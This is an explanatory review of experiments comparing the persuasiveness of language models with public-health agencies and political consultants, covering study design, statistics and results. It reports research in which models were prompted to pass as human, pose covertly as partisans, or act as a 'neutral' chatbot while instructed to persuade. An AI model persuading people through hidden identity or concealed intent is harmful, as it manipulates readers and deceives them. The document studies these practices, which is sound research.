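# Language models compared with expert and professional persuasive messages

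## What is a professional baseline, and how is a model compared with one?

Public-health agencies, political consultants, advertisers and fundraisers work professionally to change what other people think or do. Much of that work is writing, which language models can also do. A language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing. Someone gives the model a prompt, which is an instruction in ordinary words ("write 200 words in favour of a sugar tax"), and the model produces a text. Researchers have run experiments to test whether models are as persuasive as people who do this for a living, and the better experiments share a basic design.

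The researchers recruit participants, usually online, and randomly assign each one a message. The groups should then be alike on average in age, politics and prior opinion before anyone reads anything, so a difference that appears afterwards most likely comes from the messages. Noels, Rogiers and colleagues call such randomised trials the gold standard in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of this research up to October 2025, but they add that studies without random assignment or without a control group remain common.

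The control group receives no persuasive message. Its members may read nothing, or they may do a similar activity unrelated to the issue. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had their control group chat with ChatGPT about a neutral, non-political topic, so that these participants also had a conversation, but without the persuasion.

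The persuasive effect of a message is then the average outcome among the people who received it minus the average in the control group. Researchers usually report it in percentage points, which measure the difference between two percentages. A rise from 40% to 45% is 5 percentage points, although it is a relative increase of one eighth. Researchers also use percentage points for movement along a 0–100 opinion scale, so "five points" can mean either that five more people in every hundred agree or that the average answer rose by five points on the scale.

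Many teams also ask for participants' opinions beforehand and adjust for them statistically, which makes the estimate more precise. The adjustments vary from team to team. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024) put several political experiments into one chart. They used the simple difference in averages for all of them and noted that their figures might not match the original ones.

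Preregistration means that researchers file their hypotheses and analysis plan before they collect the data. This guards against choosing an analysis because of its result. When a study has several outcomes, several models and several ways to exclude inattentive participants, a team that looks at the results first can nearly always find an analysis that favours the result it wanted.

### Who stands on the human side

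A baseline is the standard a model has to match. A professional baseline is the work of people or organizations whose job is to persuade, and experiments can use that work in different ways.

An archival message is one that a professional had already published for real use before researchers chose it for a study. For example, Noels and colleagues describe a comparison between COVID-19 vaccination appeals from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and appeals from GPT-3, an early language model. Archival messages are realistic because professionals wrote them for a real audience, not for a comparison with a model. But researchers have to accept the length, format and date of the original text, and its purpose may differ from what they measure. A model that writes to the researchers' brief therefore has an advantage, because the brief describes the test.

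A professional writes a commissioned message specifically for the experiment, following the researchers' brief. For example, a political consultant might write a short case for a policy the researchers chose, while the model gets the same assignment. This comparison is better controlled because both sides know the task and the word limit. But the consultant is working in unusual conditions, with no election to win and perhaps without the polling, colleagues and test audiences of an ordinary campaign.

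Archival and commissioned messages are normally static, so participants read or watch them and cannot reply. A live persuader converses with participants during the experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited canvassers from a British fundraising firm and had them try to persuade participants in a text chat, while other participants were randomly assigned to a model. Such an experiment tests how well people and models persuade in a particular medium, and the rules of that medium can affect the result. The researchers disabled copying and pasting for everyone to keep the canvassers from using a chatbot's text, and they concede that this may have slowed people who would normally paste in prepared answers.

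The usual alternative to a professional baseline is a crowdworker baseline, for which lay people hired through an online task platform write or speak the human side. The same experiments also had one, with 132 workers from the platform Prolific who earned £12 an hour, plus a £10 bonus for the best tenth. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, which partly explains why crowdworkers are the usual choice. A comparison with crowdworkers is useful for showing how a model does against an ordinary person who is willing to try, but it doesn't show how the model compares with a professional.

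Hackenburg and colleagues also recruited debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and lay people who had come through a persuasion tournament. Both groups are skilled enough to make a demanding test, but neither is a professional baseline because their members don't persuade for a living.

Readers therefore learn little from the word "expert" alone. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models on chemical and biological tasks, requires developers who include a human baseline to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. For an "expert" baseline, developers must also give the participants' field of expertise and their education or relevant experience. The reasoning is that outsiders cannot interpret a claim about expert-level performance without knowing which experts were used.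 This also applies to persuasion, where "professional" can describe both a junior copywriter and a veteran campaign manager.

Researchers should report whether someone picked the best of several model outputs before participants saw any, since that adds human judgement to the model's work. They should also report whether participants knew who had written each message. Researchers often withhold authorship from participants so that they respond to the text and not to their feelings about machines.

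### What researchers measure

The easiest outcome to measure is perceived effectiveness. Participants read a message and rate how persuasive, convincing or well argued they find it. Researchers don't need a control group for this, because the rating records what participants think of the message, not whether it changed their minds.

Measuring attitude change takes more work. Researchers ask participants what they think about the issue, without requiring them to judge the persuader, and compare their answers with those of the control group, often after adjusting for what participants thought beforehand. Hackenburg and colleagues, for instance, averaged participants' answers to three 0–100 questions about a policy, which they asked before and after the conversation.

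Behaviour is what people then do, such as signing a petition, donating, buying or turning up for a vaccination. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), participants who agreed to sign a petition could go to a separate website and enter their real name and email address. The researchers counted only those who completed every step. Stated intentions, such as answers to "would you sign?", fall between attitude and behaviour. Noels and colleagues caution that purely hypothetical intentions can be unreliable predictors of action.

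A message can do better on one of these measures and worse on another. For example, a high rating doesn't always mean a change in attitude. Someone who already supports vaccination may give a leaflet the highest rating but have no room to become more supportive, and an opponent may think the same leaflet is well made without changing their mind. Ratings still have some value, though. A meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results), *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, found a correlation of .41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude across 40 cases, after correction for measurement error, and took this as support for using ratings to choose campaign messages.

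But that is a correlation across people, meaning that readers who rate a message highly also tend to hold the attitude it recommends. This could be true of every message in a set even if the top-rated message moved opinion the least, because generous or sympathetic readers may score higher on both questions whatever they have read. Testing whether ratings identify the more persuasive message requires comparing the messages' average ratings with their average effects.

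Effects on attitudes and behaviour can also differ for another reason. A message can only change the mind of someone who doesn't yet agree, but a signature is often easier to get from someone who already agrees and hasn't got round to signing. In exploratory analyses of the petition experiments, the effects on attitudes were concentrated among people who did not yet support the petition, and the effects on signing among people who did. A text full of facts may suit the first group, and directions on where to sign, with a request to do it now, may suit the second.

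It is less clear how far the split generalises. Across fifteen experimental conditions, Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.05 between the effect on petition support and the effect on signing, and they conclude that results on attitudes may generalise poorly to behaviour. But with fifteen points, the usual margin of error runs from about −0.5 to +0.5, so they could easily have missed a moderate relationship. By contrast, *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021), which draws on 317 earlier studies of 22 kinds of message variation, found that the relative effectiveness of messages was strikingly similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. It seems reasonable to treat a lead on attitudes as some evidence of a lead on behaviour, but not as a substitute for measuring behaviour.

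Timing also complicates the comparison, because most studies measure the outcome within minutes of the message. Noels and colleagues found few that followed up with participants later.

### A worked example

Take an invented experiment about a new tram line. Participants state their support on a scale from 0 to 100, and chance has put each of them in one of three groups. Average support turns out to be 40 in the control group, 45 among people who read a professional's message and 47 among people who read a model's message. Then:

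- effect of the professional's message: 45 − 40 = 5 points
- effect of the model's message: 47 − 40 = 7 points
- difference between the effects: 7 − 5 = 2 points
- ratio of the effects: 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4

A headline could say that the model was 2 points more persuasive, or that it was 40% more persuasive, and both would be right.

The ratio of the two effects is more sensitive than the difference to noise in the control group. The difference is 47 minus 45, or 2 points, whatever the control average is. But if the control average had been 43, the effects would have been 2 and 4 points and the ratio 2.0, with the same answers from the people who read the messages. When effects are small, a little noise in the control group can produce a large ratio.

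The study still needs a control group, because nobody could tell from the 45 and the 47 alone whether either message had worked. If average support without any message were 47, the model's message would have had no effect and the professional's would have lowered support by two points.

All these numbers are estimates from a sample, and another sample would have given slightly different ones. Researchers express this uncertainty with a confidence interval. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that, if repeated many times, captures the true value about 95 times in 100. If the interval around the 2-point difference runs from −1 to +5, it includes zero, so by the usual convention researchers report "no significant difference".

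It is very easy to read this as "the model and the professional are equally persuasive". That does not follow. The data are compatible with a professional who is 1 point ahead. They are also compatible with a model that is 5 points ahead, which would mean twice the professional's effect, if that effect really is 5. The best single guess remains that the model leads by 2. (The interval may also be too narrow as a guide to professionals in general, if the experiment contained only a few of their messages.)

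Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a medical example of this mistake. A trial compared two treatments for internal bleeding in 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested that 1,800 were needed. Its investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but their confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

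Whether the interval includes zero depends largely on the sample size. If the tram experiment had four times as many participants, with the same averages and the same spread of answers, the interval would be half as wide, from +0.5 to +3.5. It would then exclude zero, and the researchers would announce that the model won, even though the messages and the 2-point gap had not changed.

Showing that a model and a professional are about equal requires a different procedure, called an equivalence test. In the common version, which Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests*, researchers first choose the smallest difference they would care about, which sets an upper and a lower bound. They then run two one-sided tests, one to check whether the data rule out a lead that large for the model and the other to check the same for the professional. They can call the two equivalent only if the data rule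 out both. Researchers can also check this with a confidence interval. For the customary 5% error rate, the 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely between the bounds.

In the tram experiment, the 90% interval runs from about −0.5 to +4.5. The test leaves equivalence unproven with bounds of 3 points either way, but succeeds with bounds of 5 points. Because the same data can give either result, researchers should set the bounds in the preregistration, not when discussing the results.

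The bounds depend on a judgement about how large a difference matters, which statistics cannot supply. In back pain research, according to *Making 'null effects' informative*, the smallest difference that matters is 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale, because at that point patients say they feel slightly better. In persuasion, the threshold depends on the purpose of the comparison. A ministry choosing which of two leaflets to send to every household might care about a difference of one point, while someone who only wants to know whether models are roughly as persuasive as professionals might accept five. A successful test shows only that any remaining difference is too small to matter by the chosen standard, since no test can show that the difference is exactly zero.

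## Do models write better health messages than public-health agencies?

The two main comparisons between models and public-health agencies both concern vaccines and seem to contradict each other. In the earlier one, people rated an early language model's messages above the CDC's. In the later one, parents who read government text became at least as willing to vaccinate their children as parents who talked to a much stronger model.

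### GPT-3 against the CDC

Karinshak, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Working with AI to persuade*, studied whether GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could write messages in favour of COVID-19 vaccination. The model's training text ended in 2019 and contained nothing about the disease, though it included a lot about flu vaccines and earlier epidemics.

Their first study looked only at what the model produced. They counted a message as usable without edits if it was accurate, dealt with COVID-19 vaccination and tried to persuade. They tried three ways of prompting:

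- With a bare instruction and no examples, 4 of 30 messages were usable (13.3%).
- With an instruction followed by two sample messages, 16 of 52 were usable (30.8%).
- With a bare instruction to a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had adapted to follow instructions, 2 of 10 were usable (20%).

Some messages had serious errors. One warned the reader about rubella, and another described a nasal-spray vaccine called "CAIV-19" that the US drug regulator had supposedly approved. With sample messages in the prompt, only 57.7% of the output was accurate, even though the researchers counted messages with no factual claims as accurate. The samples that raised the success rate were the kind of text that government agencies publish, so the most productive method relied partly on professional writing.

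For the second study, the researchers chose ten usable messages from 92 GPT-3 outputs to represent the model at its best. They took another ten from the CDC's vaccination toolkit and its recent social media posts. The GPT-3 messages averaged 49.2 words and the CDC messages 65.1. Participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a platform where people do small tasks for pay, and 852 remained after the researchers excluded those who had rushed. Each participant read one randomly assigned message, with no author named, and answered questions about it.

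The researchers had predicted that the CDC would win, but GPT-3 scored higher on all three outcomes. Two of these were ratings of the message, for perceived effectiveness and for the strength of its argument. The third was the participant's attitude to vaccination after reading. The test statistics were F = 4.43 for effectiveness, 9.03 for argument strength and 17.77 for attitude. (A larger F means that chance is a less likely explanation, and all three passed the usual 5% threshold.)

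Most of the lead came from unvaccinated participants, who were about a third of the sample. Among them, GPT-3's messages were ahead by 0.25 points on the five-point effectiveness scale, 0.29 on the five-point argument scale and 0.89 on a nine-point attitude scale. The attitude gap is about a third of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers spread), a small to moderate effect. Among vaccinated participants, the leads on the same scales were only 0.04, 0.10 and 0.15. They were already near the top of the attitude scale, so no message could have raised their attitude scores much.

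The reported F values match an analysis that gives vaccinated and unvaccinated people equal weight, although twice as many people were vaccinated. Averaging everyone who read each set of messages shrinks the leads to about 0.08, 0.12 and 0.27, none of which would be significant in a plain comparison of the two sets of readers. There is a good case for equal weighting, since a vaccination campaign mostly needs to reach the unvaccinated, but it makes the overall result depend largely on about 260 people and 20 messages.

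Study 2 also had no control group and didn't measure attitudes before participants read the messages, so it can't show whether either set worked better than no message. Because the researchers assigned messages at random, the difference in attitudes is still reasonable evidence that the GPT-3 messages left people more favourable than the CDC messages did. The researchers didn't measure whether anyone got vaccinated or intended to.

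A bigger problem is the choice of CDC messages. Karinshak and colleagues describe both sets as having the same goal, to get the reader vaccinated, but the CDC texts don't fit that description well. One explains how mRNA works, another tells readers that a fever after the injection is normal, another gives the number of Americans vaccinated by 26 July 2021, and another advises people who want to talk to hesitant friends. Only two of the ten directly tell the reader to get vaccinated. By contrast, the researchers chose the GPT-3 messages partly because they attempted persuasion. A public-health agency also has to answer questions and report figures, and its posts reflect that. The study may therefore measure how often the CDC was trying to persuade more than how well it does so.

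### What happens when readers know the source

In a third study, Karinshak and colleagues showed participants lightly edited versions of the same 20 messages, either with no source label or with one naming the CDC, a doctor or "AI (Artificial Intelligence)". They assigned the labels independently of who had written the text, so they could separate the effect of the words from the effect of the label. After exclusions, the study had 1,496 participants, or nearly 190 for each combination of actual source and label.

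When the messages had no label, GPT-3's again scored higher on all three outcomes, by 0.33 points on argument strength, 0.19 on effectiveness and 0.51 on attitude, or between about a fifth and a third of a standard deviation. This is a useful replication, but it used nearly the same texts as before, so it can't correct for the choice of messages.

The labels changed the picture. These are the average ratings of argument strength, out of 5:

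| Label shown | CDC text | GPT-3 text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.60 | 3.93 |
| CDC | 3.82 | 3.81 |
| Doctor | 3.70 | 3.79 |
| AI | 3.63 | 3.60 |

GPT-3's lead disappeared when both texts carried the CDC's name. The CDC text scored slightly higher on effectiveness (3.59 against 3.50) and attitude (2.76 against 2.49), though differences of that size could easily be due to chance. This comparison probably matters most to an agency, which would normally publish a message under its own name whoever drafted it.

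The AI label lowered both ratings of the GPT-3 text by about a third of a point, enough to cancel its advantage, but it did not lower the ratings of the CDC text. Participants had no way to know which AI labels were true, so this difference can't have come from their knowing which text a machine wrote. Perhaps GPT-3's warmer appeals to "loved ones" sounded wrong coming from a machine, but with groups this small the pattern may also be partly due to chance. The labels affected what participants thought of the message more than what they thought of vaccination, and Karinshak and colleagues found similar attitudes across all the conditions.

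The researchers attribute the penalty for the AI label to distrust. On a five-point scale, participants rated their trust in doctors at 3.98, in the CDC at 3.77 and in AI at 3.10. After statistical adjustment for trust, messages with the AI label got the highest ratings, so people might have liked AI's messages more if they had trusted it as much as the CDC. This inference is uncertain because the adjustment compares people who trust AI unusually strongly with people who trust the CDC less than average, and those groups probably differ in other ways.

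These label effects may also be out of date, because Karinshak and colleagues submitted their paper in January 2022. According to TechTarget's *As vaccine hesitancy grows, can AI chatbots provide public health info?*, the share of American adults who trust the CDC's advice fell from 75% to about 50% between 2022 and 2025. Labeling a message as the CDC's may no longer help it as much.

### Later models and single messages

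Two small studies of models newer than GPT-3 were inconclusive, although one would expect these models to beat the CDC on ratings more easily than GPT-3 did.

In *Working with Large Language Models to Enhance Messaging Effectiveness for Vaccine Confidence*, Gullison and Fu (2025) found the vaccination messages ChatGPT wrote itself formulaic, so they had it revise existing ones. They took six tweets, mostly from health bodies such as the CDC, the World Health Organization and a local health department, and asked ChatGPT to make each one "more interesting" in about the same number of words. MTurk participants saw each original beside its revision, without knowing that ChatGPT was involved, and said which was more convincing and by how much.

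Gullison and Fu's study gives no good reason to think that ChatGPT improved the messages, though it is too small to show that it didn't. They write in their summary that the revisions scored slightly higher overall, but the average preference among the 138 valid responses was 0.11 on a scale from −5 to +5, which is not distinguishable from zero (p = 0.46). Participants preferred the revision in the four pairs where it came first on the page and the original in the other two, so people seem to have favoured whichever message they saw first. The revisions averaged +0.79 when shown first and −1.21 when shown second. If the two positions had counted equally, the originals would have come out slightly ahead.

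Xia, Song and Zhu (2025), in *A comparison of the persuasiveness of human and ChatGPT generated pro-vaccine messages*, compared GPT-4 and human messages promoting the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that causes most cervical cancers. They compared one message from each source on each of 17 considerations that affect young Chinese women's decisions about the vaccine. Sixty students in China answered a single question about how persuasive each message was.

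GPT-4's messages scored higher on side effects, stigma and what other people do, while the human message scored higher on how convenient it is to get vaccinated. On topics where readers expect objectivity, such as the science behind the vaccine, a third set of baseline messages scored higher than both. Even if there were no real differences, 17 tests at a 5% error rate would produce about one significant result on average, so the results for individual topics deserve little weight. Xia, Song and Zhu don't describe the human writers in the text of their methods, which makes the study hard to use as evidence about professionals.

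### A chatbot against an agency's full text

The stronger test is a randomised trial by Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), reported in *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions But Do Not Outperform Standard Public Health Messaging*. In March and April 2025, they recruited parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom who had a child old enough for the HPV vaccine but not known to have had a dose. The parents were sceptical. On average, they rated their likelihood of vaccinating the child within 12 months at about 28 on a scale from 0 to 100.

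The researchers asked this question at least a week before the experiment, so that parents would be less likely to notice what the study was after and adjust their answers to it. They then randomly assigned parents to one of four groups:

- The first group received no message.
- The second read 589 to 680 words on HPV from their own country's health authorities (the CDC, the UK's National Health Service or the Public Health Agency of Canada).
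- The third talked to a chatbot that answered in the model's default style, with longer replies and bullet points.
- The fourth talked to a chatbot with instructions to sound conversational and keep each reply under three sentences.

Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o, which the researchers considered OpenAI's best model for the purpose at the time, though OpenAI has since released several stronger generations. Parents had to spend at least three minutes reading or chatting. The chatbots received each parent's main reason for hesitating, so they could start from that worry, whereas the agency text was the same for every parent in a country. The researchers introduced the chatbot to parents as a "neutral, non-judgmental AI", which described its tone at most, because they had instructed it to persuade.

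In the first version of the paper, which covers the 930 parents who finished, the conversational chatbot raised intention by 7.1 points over no message, and the default chatbot raised it by 10.3 points. The standardised effects were 0.30 for the conversational chatbot, 0.44 for the default chatbot and 0.52 for the agency text. The conversational chatbot raised intention by 5.2 points less than the agency text, a significant difference. The default chatbot's effect did not differ significantly from the agency text's.

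Counting only the parents who finished has a drawback. About 84% of those assigned to the agency text ended up in that analysis, but only about 69% of those assigned to a chatbot. If the parents who dropped out of the chatbot groups were the least open to persuasion, the ones who stayed would have made the chatbots look better than they were. The version that the medical journal *JAMA Network Open* published as *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials and Parental HPV Vaccination Intentions* (2026) covers all 1,297 parents whom the researchers had randomised, and adds a second follow-up. The gains over no message, in points, were:

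| When measured | Agency text | Default chatbot | Conversational chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 13.5 | 12.1 | 8.4 |
| After 15 days | 6.1 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| After 45 days | 5.9 | 3.7 | 3.0 |

The agency text is ahead in every row, but mostly by amounts that could be chance. Immediately afterwards, it led the default chatbot by 1.35 points, with a 95% interval from 5.9 points ahead to about 3.2 points behind. This difference would narrowly fail an equivalence test even with generous bounds of 5 points either way. The only clear difference between a chatbot and the agency text is in the immediate results, where the conversational chatbot was 5.05 points behind.

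After 45 days, readers of the agency text had a higher average intention to vaccinate than either chatbot group, but the differences could easily be due to chance. *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools*, Scheffler's article for the University of Pennsylvania, where the trial's authors work, reports the higher intention and quotes the senior author, Sharath Chandra Guntuku, as saying that the effect of the agency text lasted longer. In direct comparisons, the agency text led the default chatbot by 2.2 points (p = 0.28) and the conversational one by 2.9 (p = 0.14). Compared with no message, the agency text still had a significant effect and neither chatbot did, but the default chatbot narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053). When one effect passes a significance test and another just fails it, the two effects may still be the same size.

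The chatbots probably did not outperform the agency text by a wide margin. After 45 days, the upper end of the interval was a lead of about 1.8 points for the default chatbot and less than 1 point for the conversational one. This is disappointing for anyone who hoped that a personal conversation would be far more persuasive than a web page.

The effect on parents' behaviour is much less clear. Over the 45 days, the odds of a parent reporting vaccination were 1.57 times as high after the agency text as after no message, and 1.72 times as high after the default chatbot. Both results are compatible with no effect. The odds ratio for the chatbot compared with the agency text was 1.09, which is compatible with anything from 38% lower odds to nearly double. Donations to an immunisation charity didn't differ significantly either. The researchers aimed for 431 parents per group and got about 324,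 and even their target would have been small for an outcome as rare as vaccination within six weeks.

### Why the conversational chatbot did worse

The chattier version persuaded less, which is surprising because back-and-forth exchange is supposed to be a chatbot's advantage. One possible explanation is that replies of under three sentences contain less information. Parents also found the default chatbot more empathetic than the agency text, so replies don't seem to need to be short or informal to come across as warm.

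Sehgal and colleagues used a smaller model to score how often 23 persuasion strategies appeared in each conversation. References to trusted experts and to protecting the community were associated with higher intention to vaccinate. In the first version of the paper, conversations heavy in evidence were associated with lower intention, but in the later version, a component built around evidence was associated with higher intention. The researchers warn that none of these associations is causal, since a parent who is already becoming more willing to vaccinate will have a different conversation from one who isn't. The reversed result for evidence is another reason not to design a chatbot around these correlations.

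### Why the two comparisons disagree

The choice of outcome can't account for much of the disagreement between the two studies. Karinshak and colleagues mostly measured ratings, while Sehgal and colleagues measured intention, but the different outcomes within each experiment mostly agree. Sehgal and colleagues also asked parents to rate what they had read or heard, and parents rated both chatbots as less effective than the agency text. Karinshak and colleagues found GPT-3 ahead on attitude as well as on ratings.

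Timing explains even less of the difference between the GPT-3 and chatbot results. GPT-3's lead comes from ratings made immediately after a single message and might fade with time, but the chatbots were level or behind within minutes of the conversation.

The audiences also differed. Two thirds of the MTurk participants had already had a COVID-19 vaccine, while the parents in the trial had children who were unvaccinated as far as they knew. GPT-3's advantage was larger among unvaccinated people. If that pattern carried over to a different vaccine more than three years later, which is far from certain, the trial's sceptical audience should have favoured the chatbots.

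Curation may better explain the difference. Readers in the rating study saw only ten messages that researchers had chosen from 92, while parents in the trial saw whatever GPT-4o wrote, unedited. Selecting for accuracy was much less necessary with GPT-4o than with GPT-3. A clinician checked 50 of GPT-4o's evidence-heavy replies and found no errors. But researchers can also select the most appealing of the accurate messages, and nobody did this for the chatbots' replies.

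Parents in the trial also knew that they were talking to AI, whereas the readers in Study 2 saw no source. In Study 3, naming AI as the source eliminated GPT-3's lead. It's plausible that the same distrust made the chatbots less persuasive, although Sehgal and colleagues found no sign that parents who trusted AI more responded differently, and they caution that the trial was too small to detect such a difference.

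The most important explanation seems to be that the two studies used different kinds of CDC text. The rating study used social media posts, many of which weren't written to persuade anyone. The trial used a text that was much harder to outperform. It was ten times as long and fully explained the disease and the vaccine, and parents had to spend three minutes on it.

Another trial supports this reading. *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, an older model than GPT-4o, against a CDC brochure. According to Sehgal and colleagues, parents' intention to vaccinate was higher with the chatbot, by 4 points for sons and 3.5 for daughters on a 0–100 scale. But parents had to spend only one minute on the brochure, and they spent an average of twelve with the chatbot. The extra time may be a real advantage of chatbots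 if people choose to spend it, but it makes the comparison a poor test of whether the model's words are better.

The requirement to read for three minutes may also favor the agency text. Many parents outside an experiment would leave a government web page after a few seconds, and TechTarget reports that Sehgal doubts that every hesitant parent would spend three minutes on it. Parents in the trial stayed with the default chatbot 70 seconds longer than with the agency text, although they were free to stop at the same point. A chatbot that is no more persuasive per minute might still persuade more people if it holds their attention. The trial cannot test this because it removed most of the parents' choice about how long to read.

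Trials that don't include an agency text are little help in answering this question, even when their results are impressive. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou and colleagues (2025) gave parents of schoolgirls in China access to a chatbot for two weeks. In that time, 7.1% of these parents had their daughters vaccinated or made an appointment, compared with 1.8% in a usual-care group. Sehgal and colleagues did not detect such a change in behaviour in their trial. But the usual-care group didn't get two weeks of reminders, leaflets or anything else an agency might offer instead, so it's unclear how much of the gain required a chatbot. University of Maryland researchers plan to test their own HPV chatbot against a standard CDC pamphlet, first online and then in Baltimore clinics (*UMD Researchers Will Use AI to Help Boost HPV Vaccine Confidence*).

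The rating study suggests that a model with a human editor can produce short posts that readers like at least as much as an agency's own. The trial gives no reason to expect a gain from replacing a good web page with a chatbot among people who would read the page. Neither experiment compared a long explanatory text by a model with one by the agency, and an agency would want that comparison before letting a model rewrite its page.

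## Do models write political messages as persuasive as those of political consultants?

The public-health comparisons used text that agencies had already published. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) instead tested GPT-4's messages against ones commissioned from eight US political consultants. Overall, GPT-4's messages were at least as persuasive as the consultants'. But nearly all of GPT-4's lead came from messages arguing for right-wing positions, and the consultants were all Democrats.

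The paper came out in July 2025, but its data are from late 2023, so the results apply to a model that is now several generations old.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers chose three issues that divide Americans and wrote two opposing positions on each:

- Vaccine mandates are, or are not, a good response to global pandemics.
- US elections are, or are not, rigged.
- Deportations are, or are not, a good solution to illegal immigration.

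They approached political consulting firms and accepted only people who worked, or had worked, on messaging strategy. They asked these consultants to write messages of under 200 words that could persuade a reader to agree with a position, and kept recruiting until they had three messages for each of the six positions, or 18 in all. The consultants' average age was 36. (The reported split of 43% men and 57% women fits seven people but not eight, so one consultant may not have given personal details.)

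GPT-4 also produced three messages per position in each of its versions. The researchers told it to aim for about 187 words, the average length of the consultants' messages. The two briefs were worded differently, although the researchers describe them as identical. The consultants had to write a "message" and try their best, while GPT-4 had to write an "argument" and pass as human. A consultant might reasonably take "message" to mean something closer to campaign copy, and it's hard to know whether this affected the results.

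The researchers gave one version of GPT-4 no further instructions. They told the other versions to adopt the language and beliefs of a partisan Democrat or a partisan Republican, without naming a party or revealing the assumed identity. They call this partisan role-play. People tend to be more open to persuasion by someone who seems similar to them, and covert influence campaigns have long posed as members of the group they want to reach, so the researchers tested whether doing the same would make a model more persuasive.

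The participants were 4,955 Americans, split almost evenly between Republicans and Democrats. The researchers randomly assigned them to nine groups of about 550 each:

- a control group that read nothing
- two groups that read consultants' messages, either for or against the three statements
- two groups that read messages from GPT-4 without role-play, for or against
- two groups that read messages from GPT-4 posing as a Democrat, for or against
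- two groups that read messages from GPT-4 posing as a Republican, for or against

Participants outside the control group each read one message on each of three issues. For any one participant, the same kind of author had written all three messages, which either all argued for the statements or all argued against them. After each message, participants answered four questions about their support for the statement on 0–100 scales. The researchers didn't ask for participants' opinions beforehand, but did adjust for party affiliation.

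(The paper gives a total of 81 messages, which counts nine for the control group. Since that group read none, the real number is 72, of which GPT-4 wrote 54.)

### The pooled results

The paper reports average support for a statement among GPT-4's readers minus the average among the consultants' readers. Participants always rated their support for the "for" version of the statement, such as "vaccine mandates are a good response", even when they had read a message against it. A positive difference therefore favours GPT-4 when the messages argue for the statement, and a negative difference favours it when they argue against. For example, if support for mandates after messages against them averaged 44 among GPT-4's readers and 50 among the consultants' readers, the difference would be −6, and GPT-4 would have been 6 points more persuasive.

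Without role-play, GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with both kinds of message. The difference across the three issues was 3.01 points with the "for" messages (P = 0.006) and −2.35 points with the "against" messages (P = 0.032).

The researchers had not preregistered that comparison. They had preregistered one using "aligned role-play", in which GPT-4 posed as a member of the reader's own party. Aligned role-play was 4.24 points ahead of the consultants on the "for" messages (P < 0.001). On the "against" messages, the difference was −1.08 points, which also favoured GPT-4 but was not significant (P = 0.325).

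The comparison without role-play is still the better test of whether a model can match a consultant. The consultants wrote for "a reader" of unknown politics, and so did GPT-4 without role-play. With aligned role-play, GPT-4's text was matched to the reader's party, an advantage the consultants didn't have. The lack of preregistration calls for some caution, especially about the "against" result, which wouldn't remain significant after much correction for multiple tests. But the researchers used the same outcome and kind of analysis as in the preregistered comparison, so they had little room to pick a flattering result.

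Role-play made little difference. Compared with plain GPT-4, aligned role-play did 1.23 points better on the "for" messages and 1.28 points worse on the "against" messages, and neither difference was significant. Averaged across "for" and "against" messages, GPT-4 led the consultants by about 2.7 points both with and without aligned role-play.

### GPT-4's lead was on right-leaning messages

The labels "for" and "against" don't correspond to left and right. Two of the three "for" positions are associated with the American right (elections are rigged, deportations are good) and one with the left (vaccine mandates are good). Two of the "against" positions lean left and one leans right. Each pooled figure is the average of the results for three issues, so the "for" figure gives more weight to right-leaning positions and the "against" figure gives more weight to left-leaning ones.

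The table groups the issue-level results by political leaning. It shows GPT-4's lead over the consultants in points, with signs changed where necessary so that a positive number always means GPT-4 did better.

| Position argued | Leaning | GPT-4 without role-play | GPT-4 with aligned role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections are rigged | Right | 4.14 | 6.69 |
| Deportations are a good solution | Right | 3.39 | 4.88 |
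| Vaccine mandates are not a good response | Right | 6.27 | 5.94 |
| Elections are not rigged | Left | 0.86 | −1.58 |
| Deportations are not a good solution | Left | −0.07 | −1.13 |
| Vaccine mandates are a good response | Left | 1.49 | 1.15 |

Without role-play, GPT-4 led by an average of 4.6 points on the right-leaning messages and 0.8 on the left-leaning ones. With aligned role-play, it led by 5.8 points on the right-leaning messages and trailed by half a point on the left-leaning ones.

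All six of GPT-4's leads on right-leaning messages were significant at the usual 5% threshold. All but its lead without role-play on deportations (P = 0.02) also passed a stricter threshold that allows for the number of tests. None of the six differences on left-leaning messages was significant. Hackenburg and colleagues write at one point that GPT-4's messages "consistently outperformed" the consultants', which is too strong. In their abstract, they say more accurately that GPT-4 rivalled the consultants and did better on some issues.

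The researchers didn't run an equivalence test, though, so "rivalled" shouldn't be read as "equally persuasive". Calculated from the P values, the 95% intervals for GPT-4 without role-play on the left-leaning messages extend about 2 points either side of the estimate for elections and deportations, and about 3 points for vaccine mandates, so either GPT-4 or the consultants could be slightly more persuasive.

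The small P values are good evidence about these particular messages but weaker evidence about consultants in general. Each row of the table compares three messages by consultants with three by GPT-4 in each version. The statistical models the researchers describe allow for differences between participants, but not for differences between one consultant's message and another's. A 4-point gap on one position could come from a single message that did 12 points worse than the other two. One such message can't easily explain a lead on all three issues, but eight people wrote all 18 of the consultants' messages, so two or three weak writers could have affected several rows. Hackenburg and colleagues have put the messages and the raw data online, so others can check this.

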